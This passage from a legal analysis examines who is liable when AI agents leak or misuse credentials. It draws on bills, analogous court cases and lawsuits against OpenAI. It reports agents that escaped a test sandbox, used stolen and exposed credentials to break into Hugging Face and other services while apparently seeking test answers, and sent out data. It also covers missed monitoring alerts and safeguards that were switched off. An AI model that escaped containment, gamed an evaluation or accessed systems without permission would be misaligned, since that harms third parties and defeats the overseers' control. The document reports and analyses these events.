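The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let them presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI's output if the claimant proved the fault, the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the output caused the damage. For other AI systems, probably including the retailer's support agent, the presumption would have applied only if that causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

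The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal matters less in the retailer's case than in many others because the public thread preserves the agent's post. The customers' main difficulty is finding a law that compensates their financial loss, and the proposal would not have created one. The proposal would have helped more if the agent had leaked the key for no visible reason and the claimant had to link the leak to the vendor's poor testing.

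### Bills before the US Congress

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks consider existing law more effective than new rules. She also reports that few precedents establish who pays when an agent goes wrong, so this policy leaves the question to the courts.

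Several proposals in Congress would settle part of this question. One is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the Act would create a federal claim against both developers and deployers, and would override state law only where the two conflict. An outsider would no longer have to argue that an AI system is a product rather than a service, but would still have to show a kind of loss that the final law covered.

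Hawley has also worked with Senator Chris Murphy on a bill about agents that hack. Graham reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that the senators had introduced the bill, which he described as making agent operators and developers liable under both civil and criminal law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), however, called it "upcoming" the same day. The bill seems to fit an agent that uses a stolen key better than one that gives a key away, because in the retailer's case the stranger did the hacking.

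Other drafts would impose a duty of care, which might make negligence claims easier. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, that draft could override California's AB 316, so claimants might gain a federal duty of care but lose a state rule that helps them.

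The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released on 7 October 2026, is the proposal closest to the customers' problem. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan calls it a discussion draft, which is an earlier stage than a bill before Congress. The definition of harm would be the most important part of any final version for the retailer's customers. If it left out financial loss, they would still have to seek their $300,000 from the retailer.

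## How have courts treated people and ordinary software that failed in a similar way?

Until a court or legislature deals directly with leaked credentials, both sides in a dispute like the retailer's will argue from cases about human workers and other software. The closest case is a lawsuit over support staff who allegedly gave passwords to a stranger on the phone. The others concern an update that crashed computers, a tool that screened job applicants, a trading program that sold at an absurd price, and two AI systems that made false statements. The American cases are all at an early stage, where the judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim.

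### Service desk staff who gave away passwords

Clorox, an American company that makes cleaning products, hired the IT company Cognizant in 2013 to run its employee service desk, which reset passwords among other things. In August 2023 a hacker phoned the desk, posed as a Clorox employee and asked for network access. According to Clorox's complaint, quoted by Carrier Management (2025), Cognizant "handed the credentials right over."

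Clorox sued Cognizant in Alameda County, California, in July 2025. Clorox says it had told Cognizant's staff to verify callers before resetting anything. The complaint includes three partial transcripts in which staff allegedly reset passwords without asking for proof of identity, such as a manager's name. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox wants $380 million plus punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the claimant. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists four claims: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith that comes with every contract, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation.

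Cognizant answered that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", not to manage cyber security, and that it had performed those services reasonably. In a statement to Cyber Daily, it also blamed Clorox's "inept internal cyber security system." The retailer's builder could similarly argue that the retailer hired it to build a support tool, not to secure a cloud account, and that a well-run company would have noticed the stranger sooner.

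In March 2026 the judge dismissed Clorox's misrepresentation claim but let most of the lawsuit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The contract capped damages and excluded consequential loss, but made exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note by the law firm Hunton, explains that the judge therefore declined to strike out the $380 million claim at the start. Cognizant's work included managing multi-factor authentication, the second check that follows a password, and the judge refused to treat this work or the handling of credentials as low-level administration. There appears to have been no later ruling, and no court has found that Cognizant was grossly negligent.

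The exceptions could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Clorox reported $49 million in expenses from the attack in the second half of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack*, and its products were in short supply for weeks. If the other $331 million of its claim is mostly lost business, the exclusion of consequential loss could remove most of the claim before the cap applied. Similarly, the retailer's contract caps its builder's liability at $150,000, but with an exception like Clorox's and proof of gross negligence, the retailer could seek its full $600,000. Hunton cautions that market terms have changed in some ways since Clorox negotiated its contract in 2013.

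Gross negligence would be hard to prove if the builder had written "never reveal keys" in the prompt. California's definition includes a lack of even scant care, and the builder would argue that the rule showed some care. Cognizant's staff had rules too, but they allegedly skipped the checks altogether, and the judge let the claim continue. The retailer would have a comparable case if the builder had seen the agent repeat fake keys in testing and launched it anyway.

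*Clorox* is the closest match when a contractor runs the agent as a service. If Cognizant had replaced its staff with an AI agent that gave out passwords, Clorox could bring almost the same contract claim, because a company that promises a service is responsible for performing it properly, whatever tools it uses. The gross negligence claim would have to change more. Vicarious liability probably would not apply to software, so Clorox would have to show that Cognizant itself had chosen, tested or supervised the agent badly. The case is a less close match for the retailer, which ran the agent itself.

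Clorox also had a contract with the company it sued, which the retailer's 40,000 customers do not. A ruling from the same month is more useful to them. It concerned a 2024 breach at the education software company PowerSchool that exposed the data of nearly 50 million students and teachers. Some of them sued Movate, a support contractor, claiming that its negligence had contributed to the breach. Judge Roger Benitez let their claims for negligence and for negligent hiring and supervision proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). He also found that they had shown enough harm to sue in federal court.

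The retailer's customers could cite this ruling against the builder, because they too would be suing a contractor that worked for the company holding their data. The builder would reply that it had configured a tool and left, whereas Movate provided continuing support. That reply would be weaker if the builder was still maintaining the agent when the key leaked.

### An update that crashed 8 million computers

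On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia over losses of about $500 million. Their contract limited CrowdStrike's liability.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike to go ahead. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge also noted that CrowdStrike's president had admitted the company did something "horribly wrong", according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She let Delta pursue a claim for computer trespass and a narrowed fraud claim over an alleged promise not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers.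 She rejected other claims, including one for product liability, as Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported.

Delta has not yet escaped the liability cap. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that even if Delta won, Georgia law would limit it to "single-digit millions of dollars", and according to Transportation Today, the ruling suggests that the contract will cap any damages. Delta's best way past the cap is to prove gross negligence, because Georgia courts generally refuse to apply such caps to gross negligence claims. The May ruling is only weak evidence that Delta can prove it, because Georgia judges can dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain that it cannot succeed. Ellerbe called the standard "indulgent", as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. No court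 appears to have ruled since on whether the cap applies.

*Delta* would help a customer whose vendor shipped a filter that misses every key of a common type, because the vendor could have found the bug by running the filter once on a log with a fake key. But if a model usually follows its instructions and leaks a key only once in every thousand logs, even 100 tests can easily miss the problem. Failing to find it is much harder to call gross negligence, unless the vendor already knew about it from other customers.

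Delta's trespass claim against CrowdStrike may interest customers whose vendor's software opened a file they had told it not to access. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike installed the update "without its knowledge or consent." But Georgia's computer trespass law requires the defendant to know that it lacks permission, and a bug that makes a program ignore a customer's setting would not normally meet that requirement.

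Third parties have so far done worse than Delta against CrowdStrike. Passengers whose flights were disrupted brought a class action against the company, and a federal court in Texas dismissed it in June 2025, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The court relied on the Airline Deregulation Act, which overrides state claims related to airline services, so a shop's software vendor could not use the same defence.

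### A hiring tool that did the employer's job

The lawsuits against Cognizant and CrowdStrike concern companies that let their own customers down. Derek Mobley, who was not a Workday customer, is suing the company in U.S. District Court (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*). He alleges that its software for screening job applicants discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him argue that it had acted as the employers' agent.

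She relied on two points, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. The employers had plausibly delegated a traditional part of hiring, deciding which candidates to reject and which to advance, and Workday's AI had considerable authority over those decisions. On this reasoning, a company that sells a spreadsheet for sorting applicants would not be an agent, because the employer would still make the decisions.

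Mobley's argument works because the federal discrimination statutes define an "employer" to include the employer's agents, so a vendor that counts as an agent can be liable in its own right. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, notes that Lin accepted the theory under three of these statutes, one covering race and other characteristics, one disability, and one age.

Negligence law has no such definition. If the retailer's customers proved that the vendor was the retailer's agent, they would mainly gain another reason to sue the retailer. They would still have to show that the vendor itself owed them a duty of care. The GDPR is closer to Mobley's theory because it imposes duties directly on processors.

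Even in discrimination law, the theory has a problem with control. An agent in the ordinary legal sense acts under the principal's control, but an employer that buys screening software doesn't direct how it ranks people. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that "agent" in the main discrimination statute has this ordinary meaning, and that Lin's reasoning already contains a solution, which Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion." The retailer's case raises a similar difficulty because the retailer chose the agent's job and permissions, while the vendor ran the software that assembled the model's context window.

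The case is still going. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law on 22 June 2026 because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from its California headquarters. Fellows (2026) wrote in July, in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, that the courts had yet to decide whether vendors are liable.

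### What the programmer knew

In April 2017, a trading program owned by B2C2 sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 250 times its market price in bitcoin on an exchange run by Quoine. Quoine had changed some passwords without updating the program that supplied the exchange with prices, so other offers had almost disappeared. The exchange then forced several customers' accounts to buy at B2C2's price. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when market data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

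In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that contracts made by two programs were void for unilateral mistake. This rule can release one side from a contract if it was mistaken about an essential term and the other side knew of the mistake. Because the programs could not know anything, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. It could therefore do only what its programmer had set it to do, as RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains.

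The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of that mistake. Because the answer was no, four of the five judges upheld the decision that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth, Lord Mance, would have set the trades aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances.

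The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract with no person involved at the time. Nobody at the builder could have known that the retailer's agent would paste that particular log into that thread. A court could still ask more broadly, for example, whether the builder knew that the agent sometimes repeated keys.

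The court's ruling on when a programmer's knowledge counts may be more useful. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the trial judge considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software, but the Court of Appeal extended the period up to the time the contract was made. By analogy, a builder who was maintaining an agent and learned a month after launch that it repeated keys could not rely on having been unaware of the problem at launch.

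*Quoine* is about mistakes in contracts, though. In negligence, the retailer's customers do not need to prove what the builder actually knew, because what a careful builder should have known is enough. Lord Mance's approach is closer to that standard, and to Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge AI by what a reasonable person would have done. Anyone who read the support post before it went out would have seen a storage key in it.

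### A chatbot that promised to pay

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese AI app about a university. The app described a campus that did not exist and repeated the claim when he objected. It then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to Gowling WLG. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan, about $1,400.

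The court dismissed his claim. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI has no legal status, so it cannot make a binding promise of its own, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Neither side appealed. Two lawyers, Song and Wang, date the ruling to December 2025, while Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026.

A customer who relied on an agent's promise to keep a secret would lose under the same reasoning. The physician whose coding agent agreed in writing to flag unsafe practices, for example, could not treat that reply as a term of his contract with the vendor. A vendor's documentation is different because people at the company wrote and published it.

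The court also considered whether the developer had been careless. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) reports that the court treated the app's answers as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault. (The Florida judge in *Garcia* treated a chatbot app as a product, but only for claims about its design.) According to Song and Wang, the developer had taken reasonable care because it used common industry measures to improve accuracy and reminded users that answers might be wrong.

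A vendor could use this part of the ruling to argue that it only had to do what its competitors did. That is a reasonable standard for factual errors, which no developer can eliminate. It would protect a vendor much less in a case about leaked keys, because filters and separate storage for secrets are already common. Liang could also check and ignore the words in dispute, whereas the retailer's customers could not have stopped the leak.

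### Search summaries and a disclaimer that failed

A German court reached a different result about AI errors on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to subscription scams. The Munich regional court held Google directly liable and issued an interim injunction against repeating the claims (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*; PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*).

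Earlier German rulings had given search engines some protection for the pages they list. The court refused to extend that protection to the summaries because they contain new statements rather than links and quotations from other sites. It also rejected Google's argument that people could check the sources themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that only Google could correct the system and that its warning to verify the answers was not enough. In June, So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reported that Google planned to appeal. No appeal ruling appears to have followed.

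The warnings counted in the developer's favour in Hangzhou but didn't protect Google in Munich. One likely reason is that Liang was using the app and could act on its warning, while the publishers were outsiders whose reputations depended on what other people read. The retailer is in Liang's position because it received the vendor's warnings about prompts. Its customers are in the publishers' position, so a notice under the support chat saying that "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't help them.

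The Munich ruling would help the customers argue that the agent's post was the retailer's own act, much as the Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of its website. It is less useful for a claim against the vendor, because Google both built the system and published its answers. The court also awarded no compensation. German courts can order a defendant to stop a wrong without finding fault, but they normally have to find fault before awarding damages for such claims. An order to delete the retailer's post would come too late once someone had copied the key.

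### Control, promises and knowledge

The courts decided each case mainly on who controlled the system, what someone had promised, or what someone knew or should have discovered. The table shows how each case might apply to the retailer's dispute.

| Case | What mattered most | Stage | Who might cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clorox* | Promises: a contract with exceptions to its cap | Most claims continue | The retailer, against its builder |
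| *Delta* | Knowledge: an error that one test would have found | Some claims continue | The retailer, against a vendor whose filter failed |
| *Mobley* | Control: decisions that employers handed to a vendor | Continues | Customers, against the vendor, but only by a loose analogy |
| *Quoine* | Knowledge: the programmer's state of mind | Final | A builder that did not know the agent repeated keys |
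| Hangzhou | Promises: nobody had authorised the chatbot to make one | Final | The vendor |
| Munich | Control: only Google could correct its summaries | Google planned to appeal | Customers, against the retailer |

Contractual promises matter most for the retailer's own losses. If its contract has an exception to the liability cap like the one in Clorox's, it will have a better claim than a company that must persuade a court to override a cap. Customers have no such contract, so they must rely on who had control and what each party knew, and their argument about control applies first to the retailer.

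Knowledge of a danger can weaken more than one company's legal position. Suppose the builder's engineer had emailed the retailer before launch to say that the agent sometimes repeated keys. The email would prove that the builder knew about the danger, but also that it had warned the retailer. If the retailer launched the agent anyway, its customers would have a stronger case against the retailer, and the retailer would have a weaker case against the builder.

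## What could the lawsuits against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion settle?

The cases about support staff, faulty updates and hiring software apply to AI agents only by analogy. Two lawsuits in San Francisco's Superior Court concern agents directly. In both, the claimant says OpenAI is responsible for agents that left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face isn't suing in either case, and neither suit is about an agent leaking its own company's key. But the rulings could help decide when a company "knows" what its agents are doing, and whether it can still argue that nobody could have expected what they did.

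### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model used only internally. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Agents running on the models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI calls this unintended, "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations."

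The agents relied partly on other people's credentials. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said they used stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face's servers. According to an OpenAI update reported in ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, they also entered at least four other services with account credentials that were already publicly exposed.

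Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. It said they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI.

Both lawsuits depend heavily on what OpenAI's staff knew before the intrusion. The table combines OpenAI's account, as described in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), with allegations by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the non-profit that brought the first suit.

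| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices models reaching the open internet | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the software that the agents had compromised offline | LASST |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | LASST |
| 10–11 July | Agents use leaked credentials at Hugging Face | LASST |

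OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", though it adds that this is hindsight.

### A lawsuit by a group that was not hacked

LASST sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation on 29 September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST alleges that they broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, which forbids accessing a computer system, or causing someone to access it, "knowingly and without permission." It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data from Hugging Face's systems.

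Section 502 lets the owner of a computer or its data sue for a violation, but LASST owns neither. It therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over business practices that break another law. A private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says it lost dozens of hours of staff time because employees set other projects aside to explain the intrusion to officials, other organisations and the public.

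That basis is thin, but it could be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue over staff time it spent responding to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as it did not spend that time preparing the lawsuit. The doctors' association in that case had spent more than 200 hours helping members deal with an insurer's policy. OpenAI could argue that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's normal work. If a judge agreed, the case would end without a ruling on who is liable for an agent's actions.

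LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing. LASST wants injunctions and legal fees but not damages, which are not available under the Unfair Competition Law. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. OpenAI called the intrusion a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit."

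LASST also argues more broadly that OpenAI unfairly makes other people bear the burden of its unsafe decisions, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority.

### California's own lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the same two defendants on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appeared to be the first suit by a US state over the incident. Bonta also sues under the Unfair Competition Law, but as Attorney General he doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. His second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights shared by a whole community.

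California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Bonta says OpenAI told the public that it tested models under strict control, then ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

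Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts this with the 27 incidents OpenAI had made public. These incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. Bonta's examples, which OpenAI and others have identified since the Hugging Face attack, include unauthorised access to foreign government health databases. But he also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give him details of every incident, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many were break-ins.

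Bonta wants court orders that would end the alleged practices and nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could be worth far more, because a court might count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties counted this way against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh.

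OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, Boone reports. Those safeguards could help OpenAI argue that there is no longer any nuisance to stop. But if other labs have the same problem, that is evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen it.

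The nuisance claim would probably do little for victims of an ordinary leak. Its best-known modern success in California is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), in which an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors when they knew it was dangerous. The retailer's leak harmed 40,000 people, but it took away each person's control over their own records rather than interfering with a right they shared with the public.

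### What regulators and investors have heard

Government agencies are asking similar questions. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September its attorney general asked the court to temporarily stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

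The European inquiry may be limited in scope. Constantin points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never released it. The retailer's vendor could not argue that its model was unreleased, because it sells the model to shops.

These agencies can demand documents that a small company could not afford to fight for, though none of them would decide whether a supplier owes the retailer $600,000. If an agency published evidence that a vendor knew its models repeated secrets, a customer could use it to argue that the vendor had been grossly negligent.

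Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such disclosures, partly to protect themselves from shareholders, so the warning isn't an admission that Anthropic expects to pay. Still, it is slightly at odds with customer contracts that state quite firmly who bears the risk.

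### Whose knowledge counts?

A trial judge's ruling in either case would not bind other courts. In California, only a published appellate decision would, and a settlement would leave no ruling. The first decision may come if OpenAI asks a judge to dismiss a claim. The judge would then have to assume that the allegations are true, but the decision would still be informative because "knowingly" is difficult to apply to a company whose software did the hacking.

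According to Lotz, LASST alleges both that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness."

The allegation about the AI agents is the more radical one. LASST cites METR's investigation, which found that some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical." The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. If a court extended that rule to AI agents, a company could be treated as knowing something that no human there had read.

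This would matter a great deal to the retailer. If its agent had written "This log contains a storage key" in its reasoning just before posting the log, customers could argue that the retailer had knowingly published the key. A court would probably reject that argument, because an AI agent is not a person in law, and the Singapore court in *Quoine* looked to the programmer's knowledge instead. The agent's reasoning would still be useful evidence that the danger was easy to spot.

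The allegation about employees is more conventional, and the dates in the table partly support it. By the end of June, staff knew that agents had reached the internet and were moving around OpenAI's network. LASST alleges that OpenAI then resumed the tests. But OpenAI can answer that knowing the agents had got out is different from knowing they would break into another company.

Wilful blindness might not be enough to establish knowledge. US courts generally require proof that the defendant believed something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. An on-call employee who looks at an alert and wrongly decides that the test is safe has made a mistake, possibly a bad one, but has not deliberately avoided finding out. Unless LASST finds internal messages that are worse than the published account, OpenAI's conduct seems better described as careless than as knowing.

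According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That supports OpenAI's position that it did not knowingly cause the access, but it also suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was poor.

What the builder knew matters less in an ordinary negligence claim over a leaked credential, but it becomes important when a customer has to prove gross negligence to get past a liability cap. A builder that ignored a leak in its own tests would be in much the same position as OpenAI after the June alert.

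Section 502 also forbids knowingly and without permission providing someone with a means of unlawful access, which fits a leaked key better than the rules on access do. If a court held that wilful blindness, or an agent's own reasoning, counted as knowledge under the access rules, victims of leaks would try the same argument under this provision. An accidental post that no employee foresaw would still fall outside the section under the ordinary meaning of "knowingly".

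### Can OpenAI still say that it didn't expect this?

LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy. But the statute refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff," and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST, whose only loss is staff time. OpenAI could therefore argue that the statute doesn't apply to LASST's claim. The retailer's customers would not have this problem, because the stranger copied their own records.

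If AB 316 applies, the court will have to decide which arguments it forbids. When OpenAI says the agents' actions were "unintended", it could mean that the agents are to blame, which the statute rules out. It could also mean that OpenAI lacked the knowledge that section 502 requires. The second argument should still be allowed, because LASST has to prove knowledge as part of its claim, and AB 316 was never meant to make claims easier to prove. Barring both arguments would turn a rule about defences into something close to strict liability.

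Bonta avoids much of this difficulty by concentrating on what OpenAI's people did. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies" and blames the decisions to remove safeguards, use a weak test environment and continue testing. A claimant with a leaked key should likewise focus on the builder's choice to give a key to software that posts in public, because claiming that the agent posted the key invites an argument about the agent's behaviour.

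OpenAI's best argument on foreseeability is that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw, which nobody could have predicted in detail. Bonta will presumably answer that OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, had turned off safeguards that discourage hacking, and had already seen them escape. Both descriptions are accurate, so the result may depend on how much detail the court thinks OpenAI needed to predict.

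If the court accepts Bonta's broader description, the retailer would find it very hard to argue that its leak was unforeseeable, even if its agent had never misbehaved before. If the court instead asks whether the exact route the agents took was foreseeable, defendants could more easily argue that it wasn't, but this would help the retailer little because its agent only repeated what it had read.

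Warnings about one kind of failure may not make another kind foreseeable, though. Suppose the retailer's agent had twice offered customers a discount they weren't entitled to. Those mistakes would show that it didn't always follow instructions, but they would be weak evidence that it might publish a key. OpenAI's warnings were much closer to the eventual harm, so a ruling against OpenAI wouldn't settle whether the retailer should have foreseen the leak.

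### Safeguards that the company turned off

OpenAI wrote in a section heading of its report that the guardrails it uses in its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe." This is awkward for OpenAI because it means the company already had a precaution that might have prevented the harm. But OpenAI has a reason for leaving the guardrails off, since a test with them on would not measure everything a dangerous model can do.

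That reason seems to justify OpenAI's decision about the safeguards, but not its decision to continue after the alert. OpenAI could have paused the test, fixed the sandbox and started again without making the results less accurate. The retailer has no comparable excuse for omitting a filter on its logs, because its agent would have answered customers just as well with one. A vendor that ships such a filter switched off falls between these two cases, and would have to explain how that setting benefits its customers.

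OpenAI was more careful than the retailer in one respect, because it used a sandbox to enforce its restrictions instead of relying only on an instruction. METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If a court found those methods inadequate, victims of leaks would cite the ruling against any business that relied on a prompt. The business would respond that a support agent is far less dangerous than hundreds of agents built on a model with its hacking safeguards removed. That difference is a good reason to expect more from OpenAI, but it hardly justifies leaving a working key where a support agent can read it.

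The courts' orders could be more useful than their reasoning. LASST's proposed injunction against knowing, unauthorised access would mostly require OpenAI to obey a law that already applies to it. An order in Bonta's case might instead require particular measures, such as stopping a test automatically when an agent reaches the internet. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, but it would give other companies a concrete example of what a court considers necessary.

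### What a ruling would leave open

OpenAI trained the models, set up the agents and ran them. LASST relies on this when it calls the company "both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm." A judge could hold OpenAI responsible without saying which role mattered, but most disputes over a leaked key depend on that distinction. The retailer might cite a ruling against OpenAI to try to make a model developer pay, while the retailer's customers could cite the same ruling against the retailer because it ran the agents.

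The lawsuits will not test liability caps or indemnities either, because neither claimant is suing over a contract with OpenAI. Bonta's allegation that the company misled its customers about safety comes closest. If he proves it, other customers may look for similar statements by their own vendors. But in *Linear Technology v. Applied Materials* (2007), a California appeals court refused to let a sophisticated company use the Unfair Competition Law in a dispute based on its supplier contracts, so the retailer would probably have to rely on what its vendor promised in the contract, or prove fraud.

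A court won't have to divide the blame for damages either. Someone had already exposed the credentials that the agents used at the four other services, which is quite like what the retailer did. If an agent used one of those credentials to run up a $90,000 bill, the account holder could blame OpenAI for using it, and OpenAI could blame whoever had exposed it. LASST and Bonta don't need the court to settle that dispute, because they are asking it to change OpenAI's conduct, not to compensate the account holder.

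A later disclosure by OpenAI may lead to a more relevant case. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that in September the company said agents in its research environment had sent out training and evaluation data while using other companies' services. OpenAI also removed user images from hosting sites. If one of those users sued, the dispute would be about an agent that gave away information its operator was supposed to protect. The user would also have to prove a loss that the law compensates, whereas neither of the current claimants has to prove that a victim of the intrusion suffered such a loss.

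## How is the loss divided when several parties were at fault, and will insurance pay?

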